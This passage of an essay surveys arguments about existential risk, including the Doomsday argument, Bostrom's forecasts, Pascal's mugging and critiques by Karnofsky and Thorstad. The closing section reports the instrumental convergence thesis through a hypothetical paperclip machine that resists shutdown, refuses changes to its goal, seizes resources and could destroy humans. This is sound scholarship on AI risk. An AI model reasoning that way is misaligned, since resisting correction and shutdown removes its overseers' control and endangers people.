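Another difficulty is deciding who counts as a human in the draw. According to *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the choice could easily change the resulting probabilities by a factor of ten. Leslie thought that people could choose whichever class suited their question, as long as they adjusted their priors. Bostrom's counterexample is the class of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. If this class will die out exactly when humanity does, the two classes ought to give the same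 probability of extinction by 2100, but they don't. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the argument by attributing the mismatch to the way people pick such classes. We can see only past landmarks, so we tend to choose groups that we have recently joined, which makes us look unusually early in them. This is a reasonable explanation of the DNA example, but we still need a way to recognise an unbiased class.

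The choice also affects how probable the argument makes a future in which thinking machines replace us and multiply. If the machines count as people, that future has a huge population, so the argument makes it less probable. If they don't count, humanity ends early in that future, so the argument makes it more probable. Leslie didn't expect this to cause much trouble, because he thought human thought was unlikely to be transferred to machines within the next few centuries. Bostrom pointed out that many people who had studied the question expected the transfer before 2050.

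Olum also describes a consequence of Doomsday reasoning that he calls ridiculous. Suppose that a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage but leave survivors. Suppose also that people resolve to colonise space, and so multiply enormously, if and only if it explodes. Doomsday reasoning would then make the explosion very improbable, even if the star had already exploded and the light had not yet arrived.

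Wolfgang Schwarz criticises the priors instead. He argues that a growing population is more likely to keep growing, so we should not start by treating early and late doom as roughly equally probable. This is an ordinary disagreement about evidence, but only a very low prior for early doom would overcome a factor of 1,000.

The 1% therefore becomes 91% or stays at 1%, depending on which thought experiment a person finds convincing. Bracewell objected that no observation could refute the theory behind the argument. The argument also does not help anyone decide which danger to work on, since the factor is the same for every cause that would end the human population at a given size.

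### When superintelligence might arrive

Bostrom had meanwhile approached the danger from machines more conventionally, by asking when they could be built. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

Bostrom first estimated the brain's computing power. The brain has about a hundred billion neurons, each with some 5,000 connections that each carry about a hundred signals a second. At five bits per signal, this comes to roughly 10^17 operations a second. Moravec had arrived at a lower figure, 10^14, based on the computing power needed to match the retina. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, about six doublings short of Moravec's figure and sixteen short of the higher one. With a doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected computers to reach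 the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

He had much less evidence for his estimate of when the software would be ready. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years, until 2012, to learn enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to copy them. Once a machine matched humans, he expected a feedback loop like Good's, and he added that machines could copy skills from one another.

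Anyone could check the hardware dates, and in a 2005 postscript Bostrom reported that an IBM machine had passed Moravec's figure on schedule. He added that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he wrote that he put less than 50% on superintelligence by 2033, and that outlining a case for something did not mean denying that there was a case against it. He made this clarification ten years after presenting the case, which readers could have mistaken for a forecast in the meantime.

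He gave no probability that such machines would do harm. He wrote that whether programmers could guarantee the machines' obedience was "a contentious topic", and he expected people to build them anyway.

### The list of 2002

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom put machines in a list with the other dangers. Because he defined risk by subjective probability, he could set something nobody had ever observed beside nuclear war. He sorted the dangers into four groups:

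- bangs, in which a sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life
- crunches, in which humanity survives but can never develop into something greater
- shrieks, in which it does develop, but only into a narrow and mostly undesirable form
- whimpers, in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses everything of value

He ranked eleven bangs roughly by probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, just ahead of engineered viruses. The top three were the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (microscopic machines that copy themselves), nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. In his example of the fourth, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

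Bostrom gave none of the eleven causes a number, but he ranked them by probability, which limits how much of the risk superintelligence can account for. If three causes are each at least as probable as superintelligence, and only one cause can end humanity, then superintelligence can account for at most a quarter of the risk of a bang. If the total risk of a bang were 20%, for instance, the risk from superintelligence would be at most 5%. This limit is tentative, because he offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. It also leaves out the shrieks, where superintelligence appears twice, once as a machine that takes over with faulty goals and once as the tool of a small group. He thought a conventional war between people and humanlike robots extremely improbable.

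He described a direct and an indirect method for estimating the total risk. The direct method, which he did not carry out, is to give each danger a probability and subtract the sum from one to get the chance of success. The indirect method is to look for general facts about the world that limit the possible answers, and he considered several such facts.

One of these facts is that we have seen no sign of life beyond Earth. Somewhere between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible across space there must be at least one extremely improbable step, known as the Great Filter. It may lie behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, in which case the silence is no cause for alarm, or it may lie ahead, in which case nearly every civilisation may destroy itself. The silence is about equally probable either way, so it barely changes the odds, and Bostrom agreed that we cannot learn much from it.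 He thought it would be bad news to find independently evolved life on another planet, because this would suggest that the early steps are easy. The silence is an especially poor guide to danger from machines, because a machine that killed its makers could then colonise the galaxy, and we would expect to see some sign of it.

He also considered what people can infer from their own position as observers. He thought applying the Doomsday argument to humanity's actual case would be a mistake, so it did not affect his estimate. His point that survivors will always see a record of survival removes one reason to feel safe, but it is not evidence of danger.

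His simulation argument comes closer to positive evidence. An advanced civilisation could have enough computing power to simulate vast numbers of people like us. If many civilisations did so, almost everyone with experiences like ours would be simulated. A person who believes they are not in a simulation must therefore accept either that humanity is almost certain never to reach that stage, or that almost no civilisation that reaches it contains anyone who runs many such simulations. Bostrom called this conclusion pessimistic. It gives some support to a higher estimate of disaster, but how much depends on how the person divides their belief between the two possibilities, which the argument does not settle. Someone who thinks advanced civilisations would forbid such simulations can accept the reasoning and remain optimistic.

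Finally, he suggested that films and novels distort what people find plausible. Sudden extinction without heroes makes a dull story, so people may underestimate its likelihood. But he called the research on how people misjudge risks ambiguous, and warned that even a firm finding about personal risks might not apply to the end of the world.

Bostrom concluded that putting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion. The evidence gives some support to the word he used just before, "substantial", because he had described several ways new technology might kill everyone, and it is hard to see how anybody in 2002 could have ruled them all out. But nothing in the paper leads to 25% in particular. Four independent dangers of about 7% each would produce that figure, as would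 many other combinations, but he did not commit to any of them.

The paper also gave no period for the 25%. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom described it as the probability of disaster "in this century". The period makes a large difference because, if the danger is constant, 25% over five centuries is less than 6% per century.

### Why the exact figure mattered little to him

Bostrom wrote that even if the probability were only about 1%, the subject would deserve very serious attention because so much was at stake. This resembles Good's 1970 remark about small chances and enormous repercussions.

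A drawback of this reasoning is that evidence has little influence on the conclusion. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Someone could start at 25%, find evidence against disaster with a likelihood ratio of 33, drop to 1%, and still give the subject very serious attention. That seems right for deciding whether to study a danger, since study costs little. It is harder to defend for expensive decisions, where the difference between 25% and 1% should matter.

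He also proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Extinction is possible whatever anyone does, so he argued that maximin implies we should all party as if there were no tomorrow. He presented maxipok as a way to set priorities and accepted that other moral aims count too.

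Following maxipok requires knowing how much each action changes the probability of disaster, which is harder than judging that the probability is substantial. Bostrom, for example, thought it desirable to get superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, above all by shortening the period in which people had destructive nanotechnology and no defence against it. As with Moravec's gamble, this is good advice only if superintelligence removes more risk than it adds. Bostrom's ranking of the dangers, with nanotechnology first and superintelligence fourth, gives the advice some support, but nobody could check whether it met that condition without numbers.

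### Joy, Rees and Posner

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in "Why the future doesn't need us", published in *Wired* in 2000. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. This was a narrower version of Butler's remedy, and it too would mean giving up a great deal for little benefit if the danger turned out to be small. Bostrom thought that some people would keep developing profitable technologies despite a ban. He preferred to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect people.

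The astronomer Martin Rees was more pessimistic than Leslie or Bostrom. According to Bostrom, Rees's 2003 book *Our Final Hour* put the odds that we will survive the twenty-first century at no better than 50%. Bostrom's summary leaves open whether "we" meant the human species or present-day civilisation, which could collapse without everybody dying. In a later preface, to *The Era of Global Risk*, Rees wrote that this century is the first of the Earth's 45 million in which one species can determine the future of the whole biosphere. That is a reason to think the century is unusual, but it isn't enough to derive 50% or any other probability.

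If the risk is constant, Leslie's 30% over five centuries is about 7% per century, so Rees's figure was about seven times as high. These writers therefore agreed much less than a list of their percentages suggests. Their views were also not independent, since Bostrom had read Leslie's book and called it excellent. Bostrom noted that people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them, but he still found it unsettling that everyone who had studied the subject seemed to think the risk was serious.

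In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American legal scholar Richard Posner rated the risk "significant", according to Bostrom, and gave no numerical estimate. He applied cost-benefit analysis, which economists use for roads and dams, to human extinction. The method multiplies the loss by its probability and compares the result with the cost of prevention. To use invented figures, if we value each of six billion lives at $1 million, extinction would cost $6,000 trillion. If some danger has a one in ten million chance of causing extinction each year, the expected loss is $600 million a year, and a precaution that halves that chance is worth up to $300 million a year.

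The calculation also works backwards. If a government spends $6 million a year to remove a danger, and spends no more than it thinks the danger justifies, then dividing $6 million by $6,000 trillion gives the probability it is implicitly using, which is one in a billion. If the money removes only a tenth of the danger, the implied probability rises to one in a hundred million. This method is useful for comparing dangers and for showing officials the probabilities their budgets imply.

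The inverse method, which infers the probability of a catastrophe from spending to prevent it, works badly for a takeover by machines. Hardly anyone was spending money to prevent one in 2004, so the method would have implied a probability close to zero, even though governments had not assessed the danger. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. Spending can also be low for political reasons. A country with 5% of the world's people that counts only its own losses will spend as if extinction were a twentieth as bad as it is, and the inverse method will then understate the country's estimate of the probability by a factor of twenty.

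## How large a loss was claimed, and whether it can outweigh a small probability

A cost-benefit calculation like Posner's gives a very different result if it includes people who have not been born yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many of them there could be if humanity spread to other stars. His numbers are so large that even a tiny probability of losing those lives gives a huge expected loss. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone should act on that result.

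### Counting future lives

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power computers running at 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating one human brain takes 10^17 operations a second. Each star could then support 10^25 simulated people, and all the stars together could support 10^38. If each person lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second of delay.

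This assumes that a simulated person is a person. Anyone who shares Leslie's doubts about conscious computers has reason to leave the simulations out. Bostrom also gave an estimate for biological humans. Assuming ten billion of them around an average star, 10^23 people could be alive at a time, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives. He wrote that only the huge size of the numbers mattered, not their exact values.

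He also assumed that these lives would be worth living, that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today, and that an extra happy person adds as much value when trillions of others already exist. He thought the conclusion would hold even if the last two assumptions were only partly true. Many people reject a more basic assumption, that it is a loss if a happy person never comes into existence.

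Bostrom concluded from these figures that making settlement more likely matters more than making it happen sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could speed up or delay settlement by a few decades at most. If the settled future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would justify a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years. He therefore advised utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, to prioritize reducing existential risk above everything else.

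In 2013 Bostrom repeated the argument, assuming a future without space travel or simulated people. He supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then be worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes and criticises this calculation in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023).

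The multiplication is correct, but nobody could ever detect such a small change in the risk, so donors could not check a project's claim to have made it.

### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Pascal’s Mugging*, a blog post about what can go wrong with this kind of multiplication. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is more than seven trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of three more than seven trillion levels high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. (The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God.)

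Even if the threat is extremely improbable, the expected loss can be enormous under the formal rule that Yudkowsky was considering. Under that rule, a hypothesis loses probability only as its shortest description gets longer, and 3^^^^3 takes just a few symbols to write. The number of victims can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he admitted that he could not give a satisfactory reason. He worried about an AI that followed the rule strictly, because it would have no instinct to dismiss the threat.

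*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger offers to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that he will get them. The expected gain is therefore 100 days, compared with the one day he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

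Pascal's mistake may be agreeing that the mugger is equally likely to keep any promise, however generous. He was more careful earlier in the dialogue, when he allowed perhaps a one in a thousand chance of getting 100 livres back but a much smaller chance of getting 20,000. If the probability always falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a larger promise can't make the offer worth accepting. This reasoning makes sense for a mugger, who can say any number he likes. It is harder to apply to Bostrom's future lives, because he got the number of stars from astronomy.

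A later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, removes the magic, so replying that magic doesn't exist is no longer enough. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it.

People who worry about AI often reply that they do not rely on multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes. The journalist Dylan Matthews had complained that nobody can tell whether an AI risk charity cuts the odds of doom by 10^-17 or by a number with dozens more zeros after the decimal point. If 10^54 future lives are at stake, as in the argument he was criticising, a cut of 10^-17 would be worth 10^37 lives, but a cut of 10^-60 only a millionth of one life. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) agreed that this type of argument is shaky, but answered that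 the AI risk movement "neither depends on it nor uses it very often".

This reply is fair about the danger itself, since Leslie's 30% and Bostrom's 25% for all causes were not tiny. But the chance that one person's contribution prevents a disaster can be tiny even if the disaster is likely. That alone is not a good reason to do nothing. If ten thousand researchers could together reduce the risk by one percentage point, each one's average share would be one in a million, and it would be a mistake for all of them to give up because their shares were so small. They do need some reason to believe that their combined work could reduce the risk by that much.

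### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that multiplying rough guesses and acting on the answer was a statistical mistake. One example in his *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same adjustment lowers the new restaurant's rating to 3.97 and the older one's only to 4.70.

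Karnofsky argued that people should pull a rough estimate of a project's value towards the average in the same way. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose that before seeing the estimate, you believe the values of possible actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with variance σp². You then see an estimate X, whose error is also normal and has variance σe². Bayes' rule gives an average of zero and X, each weighted by one divided by its variance. This simplifies to:

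adjusted value = X × σp² ÷ (σp² + σe²)

If the estimate is precise, σe² is small and X hardly changes. If σp is 1 and σe is 1,000, an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to 1,000 ÷ 1,000,001, or about 0.001.

For the mugging, Karnofsky assumed that the typical error is as large as the estimate, because the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. With σp equal to 1, the formula becomes X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so extravagant promises are worth less than modest ones. He contrasted this with allowing a 99.99% chance that the whole estimate is wrong, which leaves a value of 0.0001 × X. That value still grows without limit as X does.

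This result depends on the error growing with the claim. If σe stays at 10, a claim of 1,000 is worth about 9.9 and a larger claim is worth more. The result also depends on the prior being a normal distribution, or bell curve. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, mainly criticises this assumption. Under a normal prior, a value ten standard deviations from the centre is about 10^22 times less probable than one at the centre. Someone who starts with this prior has nearly ruled out an extremely effective project before looking at any evidence.

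The reply illustrates Karnofsky's point with an imaginary invention called a metawidget. It has a 50% chance of being worth 1, a one in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and is otherwise worth nothing. An analysis of the metawidget gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If the analysis gives 100, the likelihood ratio in favour of 100 is only 4, and the expected value rises from 0.51 to about 0.54.

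Suppose instead that it had a one in 100 chance of being worth 100 from the start. The same analysis raises the expected value from 1.5 to about 4.4, and most of that comes from the extreme outcome. This second prior has fat tails, meaning that it gives extreme values more probability than a bell curve does. People with such a prior should still discount a rough estimate heavily, but the discount may be too small to cancel out a very large payoff.

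The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that estimates need adjusting, but he thought a normal prior was the wrong one for cases like the mugging. Karnofsky answered that a normal prior was a better approximation than Ord believed, and that most of his argument did not depend on it. Data probably could not have settled the disagreement, because nobody has a record of past attempts to save humanity that shows how often they were worth a great deal.

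### If the danger never passes

Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) makes a different objection, that reducing the danger in this century is worth much less if humanity is likely to be destroyed in the next one. This objection applies even to someone who counts every future life and accepts multiplying small probabilities by large numbers. Thorstad starts with a simple model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction.

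If the risk is 20% a century, surviving this century is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, which adds up to five centuries, including this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so the cut is worth 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century.

The answer is the same if the risk is 2% a century. Surviving is then worth 50 centuries, but a tenth of the risk is only 0.2 percentage points, and 0.2% of 50 is again 0.1. In this model, a higher estimate of the danger does not strengthen the case for reducing it by a given fraction, and it weakens the case for reducing it by a given number of percentage points. Writers who argue both that the risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value may therefore be undermining their own case, as *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) also argues.

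Assuming that later centuries will be more valuable raises the value of the cut less than one might expect. If the risk stays at 20%, the cut is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century, even if the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one, the twentieth 400 times, and so on.

The same reasoning reduces Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives. His 10^16 lives require humanity to last for ten million centuries, and even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long requires the risk to be below about two in a million per century. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity's expected future is five centuries with a billion lives in each, so reducing this century's risk by 10^-8 saves an expected 50 lives. Bostrom's larger figure is right only if someone reduces the total risk over the whole billion years by 10^-8, and people today have little control over what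 happens in a million years. The problem is worse for his 2003 figures, because even light takes tens of millions of years to cross the supercluster.

Other dangers to humanity also reduce the expected benefit of preventing any one catastrophe. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of reducing the risk of biological catastrophes. In one of their models, it was at most $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad included a 20% risk per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $50 and $200, because something else would probably end humanity before most of those years could be lived.

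### Why the danger might pass

The usual answer is that humanity is in what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls a "time of perils". On this view, new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will fall to a low level if people get through it. The table uses Thorstad's formula to give the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

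| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the risk drops to 0.01% right after this century, cutting this century's risk is worth about 200 centuries, or 2,000 times as much as if the risk never drops. The cut is therefore worth this much only if the later drop is both large and soon.

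The past gives some evidence that a low risk is possible. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, and if the risk had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in 500 million. This evidence is limited because survivors always see a record of survival, and because almost all of the record comes from a time when nobody had the means to destroy humanity. It does not show that a species with those means can become safe again.

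Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad complains that they do not explain how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Greater unity between nations, for example, might lead countries to count everyone's losses instead of only their own. A country with 5% of the world's people would then count losses twenty times as large, but a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction.

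Thorstad thinks the best argument for a time of perils is probably an economic one from Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, this can reduce the risk quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most people who think the risk is high are worried about new technology. It also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, when in practice each country would prefer the others to pay for safety.

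Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but by Ord's estimates, removing all natural risks would hardly change the total existential risk. He puts that total at one in six this century, and all natural risks together at one in 10,000 over the next century.

Thorstad defers the argument that matters most for warnings about AI, which is that a superintelligence kept under human control might prevent every other disaster and end the dangerous period within a century or two. Success at controlling the machine would then decide the whole future, as in the top rows of the table. The only support for this argument is the same speculation about superintelligence that produced the warnings. A machine able to stop every war and every dangerous experiment would also need enormous power over people, and misusing that power could itself be an existential disaster.

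Defenders do not have to be sure that the risk will fall. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the best case in the table can count a tenth of its 200 centuries, or 20. Thorstad concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false", and a person could agree with him and still give it a 10% chance. This is a good answer as long as the probability has some support. But the defender could just as easily imagine a later risk of one in a billion, which would make the value 100,000 times as large. Unless the probability falls as the imagined future gets safer, the defender is making the same mistake Pascal made when he handed over his wallet.

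### If only people now alive count

In 2003, Bostrom also considered the view that we have duties to people who exist or will exist anyway, but no duty to create more people. On this view, he wrote, extinction would be bad mainly because it would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion lives. He compared this loss with the harm done by poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that for people who hold this view, reducing existential risk should be "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

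Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a reduction of 10^-8 in the risk of extinction saves 80 lives on average, compared with a hundred million in Bostrom's calculation. GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on malaria nets could save a life, so at that price the reduction is worth buying only if it costs no more than $400,000. A reduction of one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average and is worth $400 billion. The case for large reductions therefore doesn't depend on counting future people, provided somebody can show how to achieve such reductions.

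Asteroids are a useful comparison because geologists know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. The LessWrong reply to Karnofsky assumes that an impact large enough to kill everyone happens once every hundred million years, and that ruling out an imminent one costs about $100 million. On those assumptions, saving each existing life costs roughly $10,000, which is more than it costs to save a life with malaria nets. When the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill included future lives in an estimate for earlier asteroid searches, the cost was fourteen cents per life saved. Nearly all the value in their estimate therefore comes from people who do not exist yet.

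For AI, the same reply cites an estimate by Anna Salamon that research on the risk saves eight existing lives per dollar. If she was right, the research would be an extraordinary bargain even if future generations weren't counted. But she had to guess at the danger from machines that nobody had built, and at how much research would help. Karnofsky's formula shrinks this sort of estimate most.

Leaving out future people also shortens the delay in developing superintelligence that a given reduction in risk can justify. Bostrom pointed out that someone who cares only about existing people has a reason to want advanced technology quickly, since it might arrive in time to keep them alive. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction, worth 80 million lives, would justify a delay of about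 sixteen months. When Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, the same reduction justified a delay of more than ten million years.

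## Arguments meant to hold without a date or a design, 2006 to 2020

In a 1996 article, Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast a singularity by 2021 by extrapolating the trend in computer hardware. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), reports that Yudkowsky later marked the article "obsolete" and no longer endorsed its date or its argument from hardware. By 2010 he and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, a research charity concerned with dangerous AI, no longer named a date. Their paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) says that they did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur and wanted "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling".

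Other writers also began to argue about what would follow if people built a machine far more capable than themselves, whatever its design and whenever it came. Good and Vinge had dated their forecasts, so readers could dismiss the danger once a date passed. The newer, broader arguments are more likely to hold if AI develops in unexpected ways, but their breadth also means that fewer observations can count against them.

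### Why they avoided detailed stories

Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. One of them, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), applied psychologists' experiments on human error to judgments about the end of the world. In one experiment, professional analysts at a forecasting congress estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same break in relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The invasion presumably made the break in relations easier to imagine.

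People also tend to overestimate the probability that every one of several events will happen, and to underestimate the probability that at least one will. If seven independent events each have a probability of 90%, all seven happen only 48% of the time. If each has a probability of 10%, at least one happens 52% of the time. Yudkowsky called extinction a "disjunctive event", because any one of several causes would be enough. On this reasoning, a warning about extinction becomes more probable as the writer adds alternative routes to it, and less probable as the writer adds detail to a single route. Reassurances can also depend on several conditions all being met. If humanity is safe only as long as a UN commission develops a technology first and then prevents its spread indefinitely, a failure at either step would end that safety.

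In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued for three broad claims rather than telling a detailed story, because each added step would make a story less probable. They claimed that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that if it is created there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value.

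An argument that leaves out the details still has several steps. Someone who gives the first claim a 50% chance, and the second a 60% chance if the first is true, gives both together a 30% chance, before considering whether anybody could control the result. A sceptic can rightly say that the warning depends on several claims all being true, and a defender can rightly say that each could come true in many ways. The rule about detail therefore does not settle how large the risk is.

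In experiments on overconfidence, researchers asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answers to factual questions, and 42.6% of the answers fell outside the ranges. After training, 19% of the answers to a later set of questions still fell outside. These results are as good a reason to distrust an expert who calls a catastrophe certain as one who calls it impossible. Yudkowsky warned that people are tempted to use such findings only against their opponents. He also admitted that AI had at first given him "not the least anxiety", because he expected more benefits from it than from any other technology. He attributed this to a known bias, in which people with little information let a technology's benefits lower their estimate of its risks.

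In a draft of the other chapter, which was about AI itself, Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that nobody could consult statistics on AI catastrophes, as they could for asteroid strikes, or rule out such catastrophes with a precise, well-tested model, as physicists might for a dangerous experiment. He thought that this made AI "more worrisome, not less". That is right for someone whose estimate would otherwise be close to zero. But it gives someone who already puts the risk at 50% no reason to go higher, because ignorance is as much a reason to doubt a high estimate as a low one.

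### An argument with centuries to spare

Chalmers set out the case for superintelligence as an argument with three premises, so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny:

1. There will be AI of at least human level before long.
2. AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. AI far more intelligent than that will follow soon after that.

By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops humans or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

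Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Some philosophers object that such a simulation would not really understand anything. He set this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

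He thought human-level AI was more than 50% likely before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. The argument depends on neither estimate, so it avoids Good's difficulty with 1978. But because it makes a claim about the next few centuries, nobody alive will be able to refute it by waiting.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may look. If someone gives each premise a probability of 90%, assuming the earlier ones hold, all three hold with a probability of about 73%. They must then multiply this by the chance that no defeater gets in the way, and Chalmers said that facts about AI alone could not settle that chance. The argument also concludes only that there will be a superintelligence. Chalmers listed both an end to the human race and a cure for all known diseases among the possible results. To predict which is more likely, a person needs some idea of the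 machine's goals.

### Goals that most agents would share

Yudkowsky argued that people can't predict how an AI will behave by imagining themselves in its place. He thought two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Humans all have much the same brain design, because a complex biological organ needs many genes at once. If an organ needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 has all ten, so evolution favours such organs only once nearly everybody has the genes. People therefore grow up meeting only minds like their own. His example of the resulting mistake is the old magazine cover on which a giant insect from space carries off a woman in a torn dress, which assumes that the insect would find her attractive.

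In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same aims, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless their designers took care to prevent it. In 2012 Bostrom developed the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal.

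Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defended the first thesis by describing how to build an example. Suppose a machine can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips. If someone connects its answers to its motors, it will pursue paperclips, and if it is very good at this, it will be very powerful. Nothing in this process would make it care about anything else.

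The second thesis explains why a paperclip machine would be dangerous. It could make more paperclips with more energy and raw material. It couldn't make any if somebody switched it off, which gives a reason for Good's assumption that a machine would want to stay on. It would also refuse to let anyone change its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it had a different one. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared this refusal to Gandhi turning down a pill that would make him want to kill people. Humans need many of the same resources and might try to interfere, so the machine could destroy them without malice.

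A carelessly chosen human goal might be little better. Stuart Armstrong, one of Bostrom's colleagues, gives the example of a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" that entombs everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Brundage (2015) quotes it in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's later book.

The two theses show that such a machine is possible and that its behaviour would make sense, but they show less about how probable it is. A step can be useful for a goal without being worth the effort. A machine that only has to make one cup of coffee by noon, for example, would gain little from a second power station. Yudkowsky also accepted that, for any given act, some possible agent would refrain from it.

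A larger difficulty is that people will not pick a machine at random from all the possible ones. Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2006. Nobody has a general method for telling whether an arbitrary program multiplies numbers correctly, but engineers can still build chips that do, because they choose designs they understand. So it matters whether the developers of powerful AI will understand their designs. He feared that they would assemble algorithms that worked without knowing why, and would wrongly believe that the result was friendly. Evidence can bear on this claim about how people build machines much sooner than on claims about every possible mind.

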